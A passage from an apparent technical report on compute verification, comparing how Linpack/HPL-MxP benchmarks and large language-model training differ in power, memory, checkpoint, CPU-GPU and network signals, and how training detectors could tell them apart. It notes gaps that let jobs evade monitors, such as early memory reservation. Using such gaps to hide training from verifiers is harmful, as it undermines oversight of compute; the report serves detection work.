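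*HPC HW POWER MONITORING* reports that NVIDIA's power readings typically update about every 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough to capture most training steps but not the faster ripple. Earlier research cited by McDaniel and colleagues found that the sensors on recent NVIDIA GPUs measure power only about a quarter of the time, so even frequent readings may miss some changes in power.

A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* explains that the GPU's power supply holds the input current for one or two mains cycles, so the building's load takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change. This hides very short events but leaves a one-second training cycle almost intact.

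| Meter or log | Typical interval | Linpack run | Training with one-second steps, no smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy counter on Frontier's GPUs | 1 ms | Plateau and any gaps between steps | Detailed shape of each swing |
| NVIDIA power reading, or Frontier's node meter | About 100 ms | Plateau; gaps visible if large enough | Clear swings |
| Standard power reading on Frontier's GPUs | Smoothed over a few seconds | Flat plateau | Blurred, much smaller swings |
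| One reading a second | 1 s | Flat plateau, or a false slow wave | Irregular readings, or a false slow wave |
| Frontier's power log for each job | 15 s | Flat plateau | Nearly flat, with longer pauses visible |
| Fast building meter | 0.5 s or less | Plateau on top of other loads | Regular swings on top of other loads |

The two logs that sample power least often are the most likely to make training and Linpack look alike, and they are also easy to collect. Frontier records the power of the whole machine every second and the power of each job's processors every 15 seconds. Seventeen of Aurora's early Linpack steps fit in one 15-second interval.

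### Where the meter is

A chip-level meter can separate one job from another, while a building meter measures only the total power. This makes little difference for a full-system run, which accounts for nearly all the computing load, but a smaller benchmark could go unnoticed in the total. For example, SAKURAONE's 768 GPUs would draw about 0.53 megawatts at 695 watts each, less than 2% of the power of one of Meta's 30-megawatt buildings.

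A building meter also picks up oscillations that computing doesn't cause. Dominion once recorded one of almost 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, and a data center's owner traced it to the site's backup power units. That is too fast to be mistaken for training steps, but a similar fault could produce a slower oscillation that might be.

Meters on the panels that feed a few racks are a useful compromise. Ardestani and colleagues trust them more than the readings from the racks' own power supplies, which consistently overestimate consumption. Each panel at Meta's site can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for about 165 of its GPUs at full power, not counting other equipment. A job's power pattern should still be clear at that level, and the verifier would not need to trust software on the chips, but any smoothing hardware in the racks would already have flattened the pattern.

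Spectral analysis, which splits a signal into its repeating rhythms, can find the pattern automatically. In *Run-time Energy-Efficiency Optimization for AI and HPC Workloads*, Hautreux, Gamatié and Sassatelli (2025) used it to find repeating patterns in the power draw of AI jobs on a French supercomputer with nodes similar to Frontier's. They aimed to save energy by adjusting the GPUs' clock speed. They mention earlier work that applied the same technique to scientific programs, some of which also repeat regularly.

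### How long a monitor would have to watch

A 30-second window from early in Aurora's run would contain about 34 steps of almost equal length, so even a very good meter would probably record only a plateau, perhaps with a regular ripple. After an hour, the steps would be 23% shorter. The fastest change comes in about the last 23 minutes, an eighth of the run, when the step time falls from 0.22 seconds towards zero and the GPUs increasingly wait for data.

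The decline in power is probably concentrated near the end of the run, so a monitor that missed that part might never record it. A monitor that recorded the whole run would provide much better evidence, since it would show a plateau, a gradual decline, a lower steady level during refinement and a drop to idle, all within a few hours. A training job can also end suddenly, but nothing in training would cause it to slow down in this way first.

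On a slow meter, repeated Linpack runs could look like a training job that stops and restarts. According to Brewer and colleagues, Frontier ran HPL four times in a row on 9,216 nodes on 18 January 2024. At about two hours each, those runs would appear as a long period of high power with a few short interruptions. A faster meter might still separate the two workloads if the steps were visible. A restarted training job should return to its earlier step rate, while each new Linpack run would start with its longest steps and speed up again.

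## What do memory use and chip activity counters show?

The standard memory reading does not distinguish HPL-MxP from training well, because both usually occupy most of the accelerators' memory from soon after they start until they end. Storage traffic is more useful, since a long training run saves checkpoints and a benchmark doesn't need to. Counters of the traffic between a chip and its own memory might also help, but there seem to be no published readings from a large HPL-MxP run.

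### Memory on the accelerators

A Linpack run allocates memory for its whole matrix before it starts calculating. According to *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026), the standard method for both HPL and HPL-MxP is to choose a matrix that fills at least 70% of available memory. On Aurora, the HPL-MxP matrix took up 117 of the 128 gigabytes on each GPU.

The trailing matrix shrinks during the factorization, but memory use stays the same. Once its side length has halved, the trailing matrix occupies a quarter of the original space. The other three quarters hold the finished parts of L and U, which the code has written over the original entries and still needs for refinement. A graph of memory use should therefore rise once, stay flat, and drop at or near the end.

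Training fills memory with several things at once. A common recipe uses 16 bytes for each weight:

| Contents | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, used in the multiplications | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights, which the optimizer updates | 4 |
| Two 32-bit running averages kept by the optimizer | 8 |

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights, on 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. At about 16 bytes per weight, the model would need about 1.6 terabytes of memory. The run split each copy of the model across 80 GPUs, so each GPU would use about 20 of its 192 gigabytes of memory for its share.

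Much of the rest is available for activations, the outputs of each layer that the backward pass will need. They accumulate during the forward pass, and the backward pass frees them layer by layer. The memory that training actually needs therefore rises and falls once per cycle of forward and backward passes, a pattern that Linpack's memory needs don't follow.

However, the standard reading usually does not show this pattern. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, keeps freed memory for the next step instead of returning it to the driver, so the reading climbs during the first few steps and then levels off. JAX, Google's framework, by default reserves 75% of a GPU's memory when it runs its first operation. From outside the program, this looks much like a Linpack run allocating memory for its matrix.

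The first stage of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which decides whether a job is AI at all, relies heavily on peak memory use, among other features. This would make a Linpack run more likely to be flagged as AI. They also measure how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. They added these two features after finding that training jobs that reserved their memory early could evade an earlier version. A classifier trained on such examples should be less likely to treat flat memory use as a sign that a job is harmless.

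Ordinary HPL can use memory differently. Goto and colleagues say that in large HPL runs on Aurora, the matrix sits in the CPUs' main memory. It takes up 717 gigabytes per node, about two-thirds of that memory. A monitor that reads only GPU memory could miss much of the matrix.

### Reading data and saving checkpoints

An HPL-MxP run needs almost no input beyond the program and a few settings, such as the matrix and block sizes, because each process generates its own part of the matrix. It ends by writing a short report of the time, the speed and the result of the accuracy test. If a run fails, the operator can restart it from the beginning, so saving petabytes of half-factorized matrix would seldom be worthwhile.

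Training starts with a burst of reading from storage. In the run that Lablup analysed, the nodes together read up to 230 gigabytes a second at the start of a session, and each loaded about 200 gigabytes into main memory over about 25 minutes. Reading then fell to almost zero because the training data was already in memory.

Text takes up very little space relative to the computation needed to train on it. In Solar Open's main training stage, each GPU processed 28 passages of about 4,096 tokens per step. At four bytes per token, that is less than half a megabyte. A monitor that starts watching an hour into such a run may see as little storage activity as it would during a benchmark.

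Other clusters read from storage throughout the run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about the Apertus model and the Swiss supercomputer that trained it, describes many small reads for data loading and large sequential writes for checkpoints.

Checkpoint writes are harder to avoid. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, each about 1.3 terabytes. That is 12.7 bytes per weight, close to the 12 bytes that the 32-bit weights and the two running averages would take. GPU utilization was above 99% during stable training but dipped briefly at every save.

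The interval between saves changed with the length of the passages. If saves come at regular intervals and a monitor starts watching at a random moment, the chance that it records none is 1 − (watching time ÷ interval), or zero if it watches for longer than the interval:

| Passage length in training | Interval between saves | Length of a save | Chance of no save in one hour | Chance of no save in 3.1 hours, as long as Aurora's HPL-MxP run |
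|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 2.23 hours | 18 seconds | 55% | 0% |
| 32,000 tokens | 3.32 hours | 32 seconds | 70% | 8% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.36 hours | 30 seconds | 26% | 0% |

Going an hour without a save is therefore only weak evidence against training, but going three hours is strong evidence. A 30-second window without a save is almost no evidence, because only about 0.6% of such windows in the main stage would include any part of one. Many HPL runs on mid-sized GPU clusters end within minutes, so a monitor could not use the absence of saves to rule out training before they finished.

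Seeing a checkpoint save is less conclusive than seeing none for a long time, because climate models and other long simulations save checkpoints too. The way checkpoints are saved may help to identify training. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) notes that a large training run can write hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, in parallel across its GPUs.

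When a training run saves a checkpoint, the pause in GPU activity may be harder to detect than the write to storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a system that copies 10 to 15 gigabytes from each GPU into the server's main memory, then sends the data to storage while training continues. Better systems of this kind would shorten the pause, but the same amount of data would still have to reach storage.

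A monitor also has to be on the right network to detect checkpoints. The Solar Open cluster used physically separate networks for GPU-to-GPU traffic, storage and management, so a tap on the GPU network would have missed every checkpoint. The operators' monitoring took readings every 30 seconds, which was too slow to time the checkpoints directly, so Lablup estimated their duration from the number of consecutive readings that showed heavy writing.

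### CPUs and the link to the accelerators

On Aurora, where the CPUs prepare the panels, the benchmark keeps both the CPUs and their link to the GPUs busy. All messages to other nodes also pass through CPU memory. Goto and colleagues describe a continuous cycle in which data moves from GPU to CPU, across the network and back to a GPU, while other GPU work continues.

The run's settings give a rough idea of the traffic. In the first step, each process needs a strip of L with about 380,000 rows and a strip of U with about 462,000 columns. Each strip is 1,536 numbers wide, and each number takes two bytes, so together they come to

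2 × 1,536 × (380,000 + 462,000) ≈ 2.6 gigabytes

The process has three GPUs and a step takes about 0.88 seconds, so each GPU would receive about 1 gigabyte a second. That could rise to about 2 if the code copies one of the strips in full to all three GPUs.

The rate of this traffic should rise during the run. The strips get shorter in proportion to m, the side of the trailing matrix, while the time per step falls in proportion to m². As long as the machine maintains its speed, traffic per second therefore grows as 1/m, doubling when m halves. Ordinary training should not produce such a steady rise.

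The pattern depends on the code. On Summit and Frontier, where the matrix stays on the GPUs, the link should carry one large burst at the start of the factorization and another at the end, with less traffic in between. According to Xue and colleagues, Huawei's Ascend chips send the panels directly to one another. The inverted blocks from the CPUs are tiny compared with a whole panel.

Training can also use the link heavily. Copying a checkpoint to main memory causes a short burst of traffic. Some training setups also keep the optimizer's state in CPU memory to save space on the GPUs, and they move gigabytes back and forth at every update. A busy link therefore doesn't rule out training, but traffic that rises as 1/m for two hours would be good evidence of a benchmark.

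CPU power readings could show when refinement begins. McDaniel and colleagues explain that any user's program on Frontier can read the power of the CPU, the memory and each GPU separately. A drop in GPU power together with a rise in CPU power would fit the end of the factorization. This would be harder to detect on El Capitan because its AMD MI300A chips combine CPU and GPU, and their sensors report a single power figure for the CPU, GPU and memory.

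### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from its main memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate how fast a calculation can run:

highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

One die of Huawei's Ascend 910C can do 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 1.6 terabytes of data a second, a ratio of 237 operations per byte. A program has to do more operations per byte than that before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by data movement.

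For an HPL-MxP update stored in BF16, let m be the side of the trailing matrix and N_B the block size. The chip reads two strips of m × N_B numbers, reads the trailing matrix and writes it back, at two bytes per number:

operations = 2·m²·N_B

bytes = 2 × (2·m·N_B + 2·m²)

arithmetic intensity = m·N_B ÷ (2·(m + N_B)) ≈ N_B/2

The approximation holds when m is much larger than N_B. Aurora's block size of 1,536 gives 768 operations per byte. A single GPU works on only part of the matrix, about 380,000 by 154,000 numbers in the first step, but this still gives 763 operations per byte. The intensity stays close to that until little of the matrix remains.

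Storing the matrix in 32 bits halves the intensity to N_B/4, which gives 192 on Summit and 768 on Frontier, where the blocks were larger. Ordinary HPL on Aurora, with 64-bit numbers and blocks of 384, reaches only 48. The Ascend code raises the intensity by merging the updates of several steps, so the chip reads and writes the trailing matrix less often.

A training step includes operations with very different intensities. In the table, the training multiplication is a batch of 8,192 tokens times an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix. Attention compares each token with the others, and the table uses its basic form, in which the chip writes the scores to memory and reads them back. Normalization rescales a layer's values to a standard range.

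| Operation | Operations per byte | Highest speed on one 910C die (teraflop/s) | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP update, blocks of 1,536 | 768 | 379 | Arithmetic |
| Large training multiplication | 2,731 | 379 | Arithmetic |
| Basic attention | about 64 | about 100 | Memory |
| Normalization | about 1 | about 2 | Memory |
| Optimizer's weight update | about 0.5 | about 0.8 | Memory |

These ideal figures assume the chip reads each number only once per operation, but real chips often have to reread some data. Measurements still show the same divide. Xue and colleagues measured only about 0.7 to 1.5 teraflop/s for matrix–vector products, against 324 for 16-bit matrix multiplication on a 910C die.

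A Linpack update and a large matrix multiplication in training are both limited by arithmetic speed, so a monitor would struggle to tell them apart. The rest of the training step is more distinctive, because a chip in training alternates between heavy arithmetic with little memory traffic and light arithmetic with heavy memory traffic. A chip running Linpack keeps nearly the same balance for most of the run.

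On Aurora, each GPU averaged about 204 teraflop/s. At 768 operations per byte, that requires at least 0.27 terabytes of memory traffic per second, or about 8% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. This rate wouldn't change as the matrix shrank, because the bytes moved and the time taken both fall with the square of the matrix's width.

However, developers are making training steps more uniform. FlashAttention, which was part of the Solar Open software, keeps the table of scores on the chip, which avoids most of attention's memory traffic. The optimizer's update is still limited by memory, but it can take a very small share of a long step.

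### What the counters have shown so far

The most relevant measurements are in *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which grouped programs by how heavily they used the processors and memory of NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A benchmark that multiplies large 32-bit matrices fell into the compute-intensive group, where programs usually used less than 15% of the memory bandwidth. Training of Llama 2 7B, a language model, fell into the memory-intensive group, where processor use was generally below 40% of its peak. Training of ResNet50, an image classifier, fell between the two.

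Linpack's low memory traffic might let a monitor distinguish it from some training. But Jain and colleagues ran the Llama training at a reduced size because of time limits on the cluster, and found that changing a program's input could move it to another group. A large, well-tuned training run should spend more of its time on big matrix multiplications and so resemble Linpack more closely. The same tests put Llama 2 inference in the compute-intensive group with the matrix benchmark. A detector that relied on these counters might therefore mistake Linpack for inference, which would not cause a false alarm for training.

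Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity can identify training. They measured the range of intensities in a set of training runs, then ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 GPU. Of these, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range. They concluded that a monitor also needs to measure how a job changes over time.

All 286 were inference workloads or forward passes, including 115 configurations of language models reading a prompt and 95 of image networks. None was Linpack. The researchers also chose them as difficult cases, so 35.3% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in an ordinary data center. The training range came from 32-bit runs. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one, which by itself doubles the operations per byte, so the test doesn't show whether HPL-MxP would fall inside the range for modern training.

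Nsight Compute, the NVIDIA profiler that Jain and colleagues used for these detailed measurements, can add 1,200–5,300% to a program's running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. NVIDIA's monitoring tool DCGM can report how busy the memory is with much less overhead, though in less detail.

### Which signals are worth collecting

The table ranks the signals by how well they should separate HPL-MxP from training. The ranking is a judgement based on how the two workloads operate, because no published test has measured these signals on both.

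| Signal | How well it separates the two | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint writes | Well over several hours; hardly at all over a few minutes | Storage records, the servers' operating systems or a tap on the storage network |
| Changes in memory traffic within a step | Possibly well, if training has distinct memory-heavy phases | Low-level chip counters, read several times a second |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Fairly well on machines like Aurora; poorly where panels stay on the accelerators | NVIDIA's standard management library, or its equivalent |
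| CPU power | Fairly well near the end of a run, if the CPUs do the refinement | Server power counters; open to ordinary users on Frontier |
| Average operations per byte | Poorly for large, efficient training runs | Low-level chip counters, or a profiler that slows the job |
| Memory in use | Poorly | Standard management library |
| GPU utilization | Hardly at all | Standard management library |

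GPU utilization comes last because NVIDIA's standard metric measures only the share of time in which the GPU is running any program. A GPU waiting for data from memory can show 100% utilization, just like one doing matrix multiplication at full speed.

The easiest readings to collect are mostly the least useful, except for traffic between the CPU and GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's detector already records this traffic, and a monitor could check whether it rises over an hour or two. Detecting checkpoint writes requires a different kind of access, but not necessarily the operator's cooperation at every save. A verifier with a tap on the storage network could find the writes from the amount and timing of the traffic alone, even if the operator encrypted them.

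## How does the network traffic differ?

A Linpack run and a large training run can send data at similar average rates, and in both, fixed groups of processors exchange gigabytes at every step. The clearest difference is that training usually sends almost the same amount at every step, while Linpack sends slightly less each time until nothing is left to send. A monitor with accurate byte counts might detect this within minutes, although there seems to be no published test.

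### The process grid

Linpack arranges its processes in a grid of P rows and Q columns. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, which documents the standard HPL program, describes dealing the blocks of the matrix onto this grid cyclically, as one deals cards. Take six processes in two rows of three, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. They would own the blocks of a matrix as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
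|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Row 2 | D | E | F | D | E | F |
| Row 3 | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Row 4 | D | E | F | D | E | F |
| Row 5 | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Row 6 | D | E | F | D | E | F |

This is the block-cyclic layout. Processes exchange most of their data with others in the same row or column of the grid.

### The messages in one step

Lu, Sao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Communication in 2D Grid-Based MPI Applications at Exascale*, list the messages that HPL-MxP sends on Summit and Frontier. In the small example, the first step goes like this:

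1. A factorizes the top-left block and sends the result to B and C in its row and D in its column.
2. A and D compute the rest of the panel, L. A sends its part along the top row to B and C, and D sends its part along the bottom row to E and F.
3. A, B and C compute the matching strip of rows, U. Each sends its part down its column: A to D, B to E, and C to F.

Every process can now update its own blocks. The next diagonal block belongs to E, so E takes over A's role, and the parts of L now come from B and E. Over six steps, A, E, C, D, B and F each have the role in turn. On Aurora's 152 × 125 grid, the role takes 19,000 steps to reach every process once, so almost every process had it twice during the HPL-MxP run.

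In a ring broadcast, A sends its part of L to B, and B passes it on to C, so A does not have to send a separate copy to each recipient. Lu and colleagues found that rings suited HPL-MxP better than tree-shaped broadcasts, particularly when the code split each message into chunks of a few megabytes. A process could then pass on the first chunk while still receiving the rest.

Ordinary HPL also sends messages for pivoting. In the example, A and D would compare their largest entries for every column of the panel. If D's entry were larger, the swap would also involve B and E, and C and F, because each row of the matrix runs across the whole grid. According to Netlib, the search, the swap within the panel and the broadcast of the pivot row can be combined into one exchange per column. The matrix in Aurora's HPL run had 28.8 million columns and the run lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to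 *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025), so it needed an average of about 1,800 such exchanges a second. If each message held two rows of 384 64-bit numbers, it would be only about 6 kilobytes. HPL-MxP doesn't pivot, so its factorization needs none of these exchanges.

### How much data moves

When the trailing matrix has side m, the strip L has m × N_B numbers, and the P rows of the grid share it. Each process therefore receives about m·N_B/P numbers of L and, by the same reasoning, m·N_B/Q numbers of U. Since m falls by N_B at every step, adding up m·N_B over the whole run gives about n²/2, so

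numbers received per process ≈ (n²/2) × (1/P + 1/Q)

For Aurora's HPL-MxP run, this is

(57,693,696² ÷ 2) × (1/152 + 1/125) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³ numbers

At two bytes per value, each process received about 48 terabytes, an average of 4.4 gigabytes a second over the three-hour run. In a ring, most processes also send about as much as they receive. All 19,000 processes together received about 920 petabytes, or 138 times the size of the matrix.

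Each HPL-MxP process used, on average, about 5% of the network bandwidth available to it. Each process had one CPU, and *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* reports that the network cards attached to one CPU can together send about 90 gigabytes a second from the CPU's memory.

Smaller machines can have more network traffic per GPU. The *SAKURAONE* run used a 24 × 32 grid of processes, one per GPU, in an 8-bit mode. If it sent one byte per number, each GPU received about 326 gigabytes during the 33-second factorization, or 10 gigabytes a second. With two bytes per number, the rate would be 20 gigabytes a second. On Aurora, where three GPUs shared a process, the average was about 1.5 gigabytes a second per GPU.

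Ordinary HPL puts more load on the network because it pivots. In the communication model from Netlib's *HPL Scalability Analysis*, the U term is two or three times as large, depending on whether links can send and receive at once. For Aurora's HPL run, the model implies 40 to 50 terabytes per process, close to the HPL-MxP figure. But HPL ran six processes per node, while HPL-MxP ran two, so each node handled about 240 to 300 terabytes, compared with 97 for HPL-MxP.

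These figures count all the data passing between processes, and some of it may never leave a server. In an example from Lu and colleagues, six servers each run six processes. If each server holds one complete row of the grid, only the column broadcasts use the network. If each server holds a 2 × 3 piece instead, both kinds of broadcast use it, but the total falls by a sixth. The same benchmark's network traffic can therefore vary with where the operator places the processes.

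### When communication takes over

When the side of the trailing matrix halves, the GEMM's work falls to a quarter but message size falls only to a half, so communication takes up a growing share of each step as the matrix shrinks. Lu and colleagues recorded message speeds on Frontier as message size fell from 2,450 to 1,350 megabytes.

Goto and colleagues found that Aurora's overall speed in its 64-bit HPL run began to drop at about the point where row swaps overtook GEMM. They compare this with Frontier, where earlier work had found that panel factorization and the waiting it causes were the main limit at large scale.

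They give no such breakdown for HPL-MxP, but a rough estimate is possible. If the machine does R operations a second and each process can receive B bytes a second, then for two-byte numbers

GEMM time per step = 2·m²·N_B ÷ R

message time per step = 2·m·N_B·(1/P + 1/Q) ÷ B

The two are equal when m = R·(1/P + 1/Q) ÷ B. With B at 90 gigabytes a second, Aurora reaches this point in the last moments of the run, when m has fallen to 1.9 million, or 3% of its original value. Real broadcasts are slower. At a tenth of that speed, Aurora would reach it when m was 33% of its original value, with about six minutes of the run left. For most of the run, the GPUs should therefore be able to keep computing while the messages travel.

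The same estimate suggests that steps may be easier to detect on the network than in the power draw. At full speed, the messages in Aurora's first step would take only about 0.03 of its 0.88 seconds. Unless the code spread them out, a fast network monitor would record a short burst about once a second, even if look-ahead kept the GPUs' power flat.

On clusters with slower networks, it is harder to overlap communication with computation. Xue and colleagues measured the communication time that did not overlap with computation on Huawei chips. With 128 dies of the oldest chip, the 910A, collectives accounted for more than 90% of that time. The code broadcast its panels through Huawei's library for collectives between AI chips, so a monitor could not treat the use of such a library as proof of training.

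### What training sends

Developers divide a large model's training among chips in several ways, and each produces its own traffic.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and an all-reduce combines the groups' gradients. The all-reduce can run as two operations: a reduce-scatter, which leaves each chip with the total for one portion of the gradients, and an all-gather, which collects portions from all the chips. Many systems update the weights between the two, so each chip updates only its own portion of the weights.

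Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across a group of chips. The chips have to combine partial results several times per layer, so developers usually keep each group inside one server, where links are fastest. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that network switches cannot observe this traffic.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into successive stages on different chips. Each stage sends its outputs to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients from it in the backward pass. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips, so tokens travel to them and back in an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip may send different data to every other chip.

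*UB-Mesh* (2025) estimates that tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, which splits long passages across chips, together account for about 97% of training traffic. A monitor on the links between servers may therefore miss most of a training run's communication.

### The traffic of one training run

Meta's published layout for training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, for example, had 128 copies of the model. Each copy had 16 pipeline stages of eight GPUs and processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step. A step therefore covered 16.8 million tokens and took about seven seconds at the average speed implied by the run's total operations and GPU-hours.

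Each GPU held 405 billion ÷ 128 ≈ 3.2 billion weights. Sending gradients in 32 bits and updated weights in 16 bits takes six bytes per weight, or about 19 gigabytes per step.

The pipeline needed much less traffic. Each passage has 8,192 tokens, and the model represents each token by 16,384 numbers, so the outputs for one passage take up 268 megabytes at two bytes per number. If the eight GPUs in a stage share the sending, each sends about 34 megabytes per passage in each direction, or about 1 gigabyte per step. Schedules that give each GPU several separate groups of layers would multiply this figure.

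Inside the server, the eight GPUs had to combine a result of 268 megabytes about four times per layer for each passage. An all-reduce among N chips makes each chip send 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the result, which for eight chips is 470 megabytes. With about eight layers per stage,

4 × 8 layers × 16 passages × 0.47 gigabytes ≈ 240 gigabytes per step

| Traffic | Sent by each GPU per step | Average rate | Where |
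|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 240 gigabytes | 33 gigabytes a second | Inside the server |
| Data parallelism | 19 gigabytes | 2.6 gigabytes a second | Between servers |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 gigabyte | 0.15 gigabytes a second | Between servers |

Tensor parallelism makes up about 92% of the total traffic, close to the share given in *UB-Mesh*. Traffic between servers is roughly 2.8 gigabytes a second per GPU. That is between the averages for the two benchmark runs, 1.5 on Aurora and at least 10 on SAKURAONE, although the SAKURAONE figure includes traffic inside servers. A monitor could not tell from the average volume of traffic which of these runs was training.

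### Comparing the patterns

Linpack and training both arrange chips in a grid, so a map of which chips exchange data would look similar in some respects. In training, copies of the model run along one side of the grid and pipeline stages along the other, and the amount of data sent along each side differs greatly. The ratio is roughly 18 to 1 for Llama 3.1 405B, whereas in the Linpack run on Aurora each process received only about 1.2 times as much of U as of L.

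| | HPL-MxP | Ordinary HPL | Training a language model without experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exchanges data | Processes in the same row or column of the grid | The same | GPUs with the same part of different copies; neighbouring pipeline stages |
| Direction | Outward from senders that change at every step | The same, plus row swaps in both directions | All members of a data-parallel group send and receive; pipeline messages go both ways |
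| Largest transfers | Over 1 gigabyte per process at the start on Aurora | Smaller strips, because the blocks are smaller | Often gigabytes per GPU |
| Change over time | Shrinks at a predictable rate | Shrinks at a predictable rate | Almost constant |
| Waiting | At every step | At every column of a panel | At every training step, and between pipeline stages |

Time spent waiting on the network is weak evidence of training, because one slow link can delay a large group of processes in either workload. An all-reduce doesn't prove that a job is training either. Aurora's Linpack code uses all-reduces in its panel operations, though Goto and colleagues replaced one of them with direct messages because delays in it could stall a whole column of processes. Their tests before a large run also include all-to-all exchanges, which a monitor might mistake for traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts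 model.

Whether the traffic stays constant over time is a much better clue. The number of weights in a model doesn't change during training, so the copies exchange the same volume of gradients at every step. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) describes a simulator that skips periods of steady traffic. This made simulations of GPT-style training 120 times as fast, with an average error of 1% in the time each transfer took. Simulations of mixture-of-experts models were only 60 times as fast, so those models might be harder to recognize by steady traffic.

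Linpack's decline has an unusually precise shape. On Aurora, each process first receives a strip of L of about 1.17 gigabytes. That strip stays the same size until the factorization finishes one of the process's own block rows, which happens once every 152 steps. It then loses one block:

1,536 × 1,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

The strip of U loses the same amount once every 125 steps. Early in the run, the L traffic should therefore drop by about 0.4% every 2.2 minutes and the U traffic by about 0.3% every 1.8 minutes. A monitor with accurate counts would record at least two drops in each over five minutes, but might record none in a 30-second window.

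Byte counts should also be more reliable than timings. Lu and colleagues describe random delays on Frontier that made the same communication take much longer in some runs than in others. A delay doesn't change how much data the program has to send, although data resent after an error would add to the count.

### If the traffic is encrypted

Encryption hides the names of the operations and the contents of the messages, including the number format. A monitor with only a byte count for each link can still measure volume, direction and timing. The drops in Linpack's traffic would still be visible if the count updates several times a second and the monitor can tell one step's traffic from the next.

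Ring broadcasts and ring all-reduces look much the same on a single link, because in both cases a chip receives data from one neighbour and passes data to the next. Readings from the whole ring could distinguish them, because an all-reduce loads every link equally, while a broadcast leaves the link back to the sender idle. The idle link moves one place at each step as the next process becomes the sender, so totals for the whole run would hide this difference.

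The best place to count traffic is probably where the servers connect to the network. Deeper in the network, one link can carry traffic from many jobs, and Aurora's network also chooses routes according to congestion. Even at the server, a monitor would have to add up traffic across several network cards. Goto and colleagues assigned row swaps to one of the four cards attached to each CPU and broadcasts to the other three. An HPL-MxP run has no row swaps, so the card assigned to them should carry much less traffic.

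Traffic at the end of a run may also help distinguish HPL-MxP from training. After the factorization, the triangular solves pass short pieces of the solution from process to process. Netlib's model of ordinary HPL treats these as messages one block long, which would be about 12 kilobytes for a block of 1,536 64-bit numbers. During HPL-MxP's refinement, the solves should likewise shift the traffic from large broadcasts to small messages, while training would return to its usual pattern after a pause.

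Jiang and colleagues built a system that reconstructs the timeline of training jobs from the start time, duration, size and endpoints of each network transfer, without reading the contents. Huawei Cloud has used it since October 2024. The system first groups GPUs that exchange data into jobs. It then uses gaps in the traffic to find the boundaries between training steps, and separates pipeline links, which carry transfers of one size, from data-parallel links, which carry several sizes. With one minute of traffic, it identified the jobs and both kinds of link with 100% accuracy, and its reconstructed timelines were within 0.3% of the real ones.

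That accuracy does not measure how well the system distinguishes training from other jobs. The system runs on a platform for training language models, and its first stage would group the GPUs of a Linpack run into a job as readily as those of a training run. A monitor could still use its method of finding steps to measure the traffic in each step and check whether it shrinks from step to step.

### Identifying programs from their traffic

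Researchers tried to identify scientific programs from their communication well before anyone proposed AI training detectors. *Automated Characterization of Parallel Application Communication Patterns* describes a tool that compares a program's message volumes, and the map of which processes communicate, with a library of common patterns. Such a library could include regular patterns like a broadcast along the rows of a grid.

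In *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012) analyzed 328 logs from programs run at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, including the linear equation solver SuperLU. They compared the programs' communication maps and the mix of operations each process used. Exact matching of the maps failed because the same program can communicate differently when its input changes. For example, a molecular dynamics code produced different maps for different arrangements of molecules. Linpack should vary less because its pattern depends on the grid and block size, not on the values in the matrix.

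*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) extended the work to 29 scientific codes. Its classifiers used the type of operation, the number of bytes, the sender, the receiver and the number of repeats, and were more accurate than the earlier methods. One purpose was to catch people using supercomputers for unauthorized work such as cracking passwords.

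Both studies relied on logs from inside the communication software, which recorded the name of every operation. A monitor with only encrypted byte counts would have less information. Whalen and colleagues also warned that programs built on the same kind of mathematics may be hard to tell apart. A classifier of this kind might recognize the row-and-column pattern of LU factorization but fail to distinguish HPL-MxP from another dense solver, though a monitor looking for AI training could clear the job in either case.

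## How well do existing classifiers handle dense linear algebra?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how an AI training detector classifies HPL or HPL-MxP. The most thoroughly tested detector is about 98% accurate on its own data, but the examples of harmless work in its paper include no dense linear algebra. A few older studies included Linpack or plain matrix multiplication, but none covered large neural networks. One of these studies found that compute-heavy programs were hard to tell apart by power draw.

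### The most relevant detector

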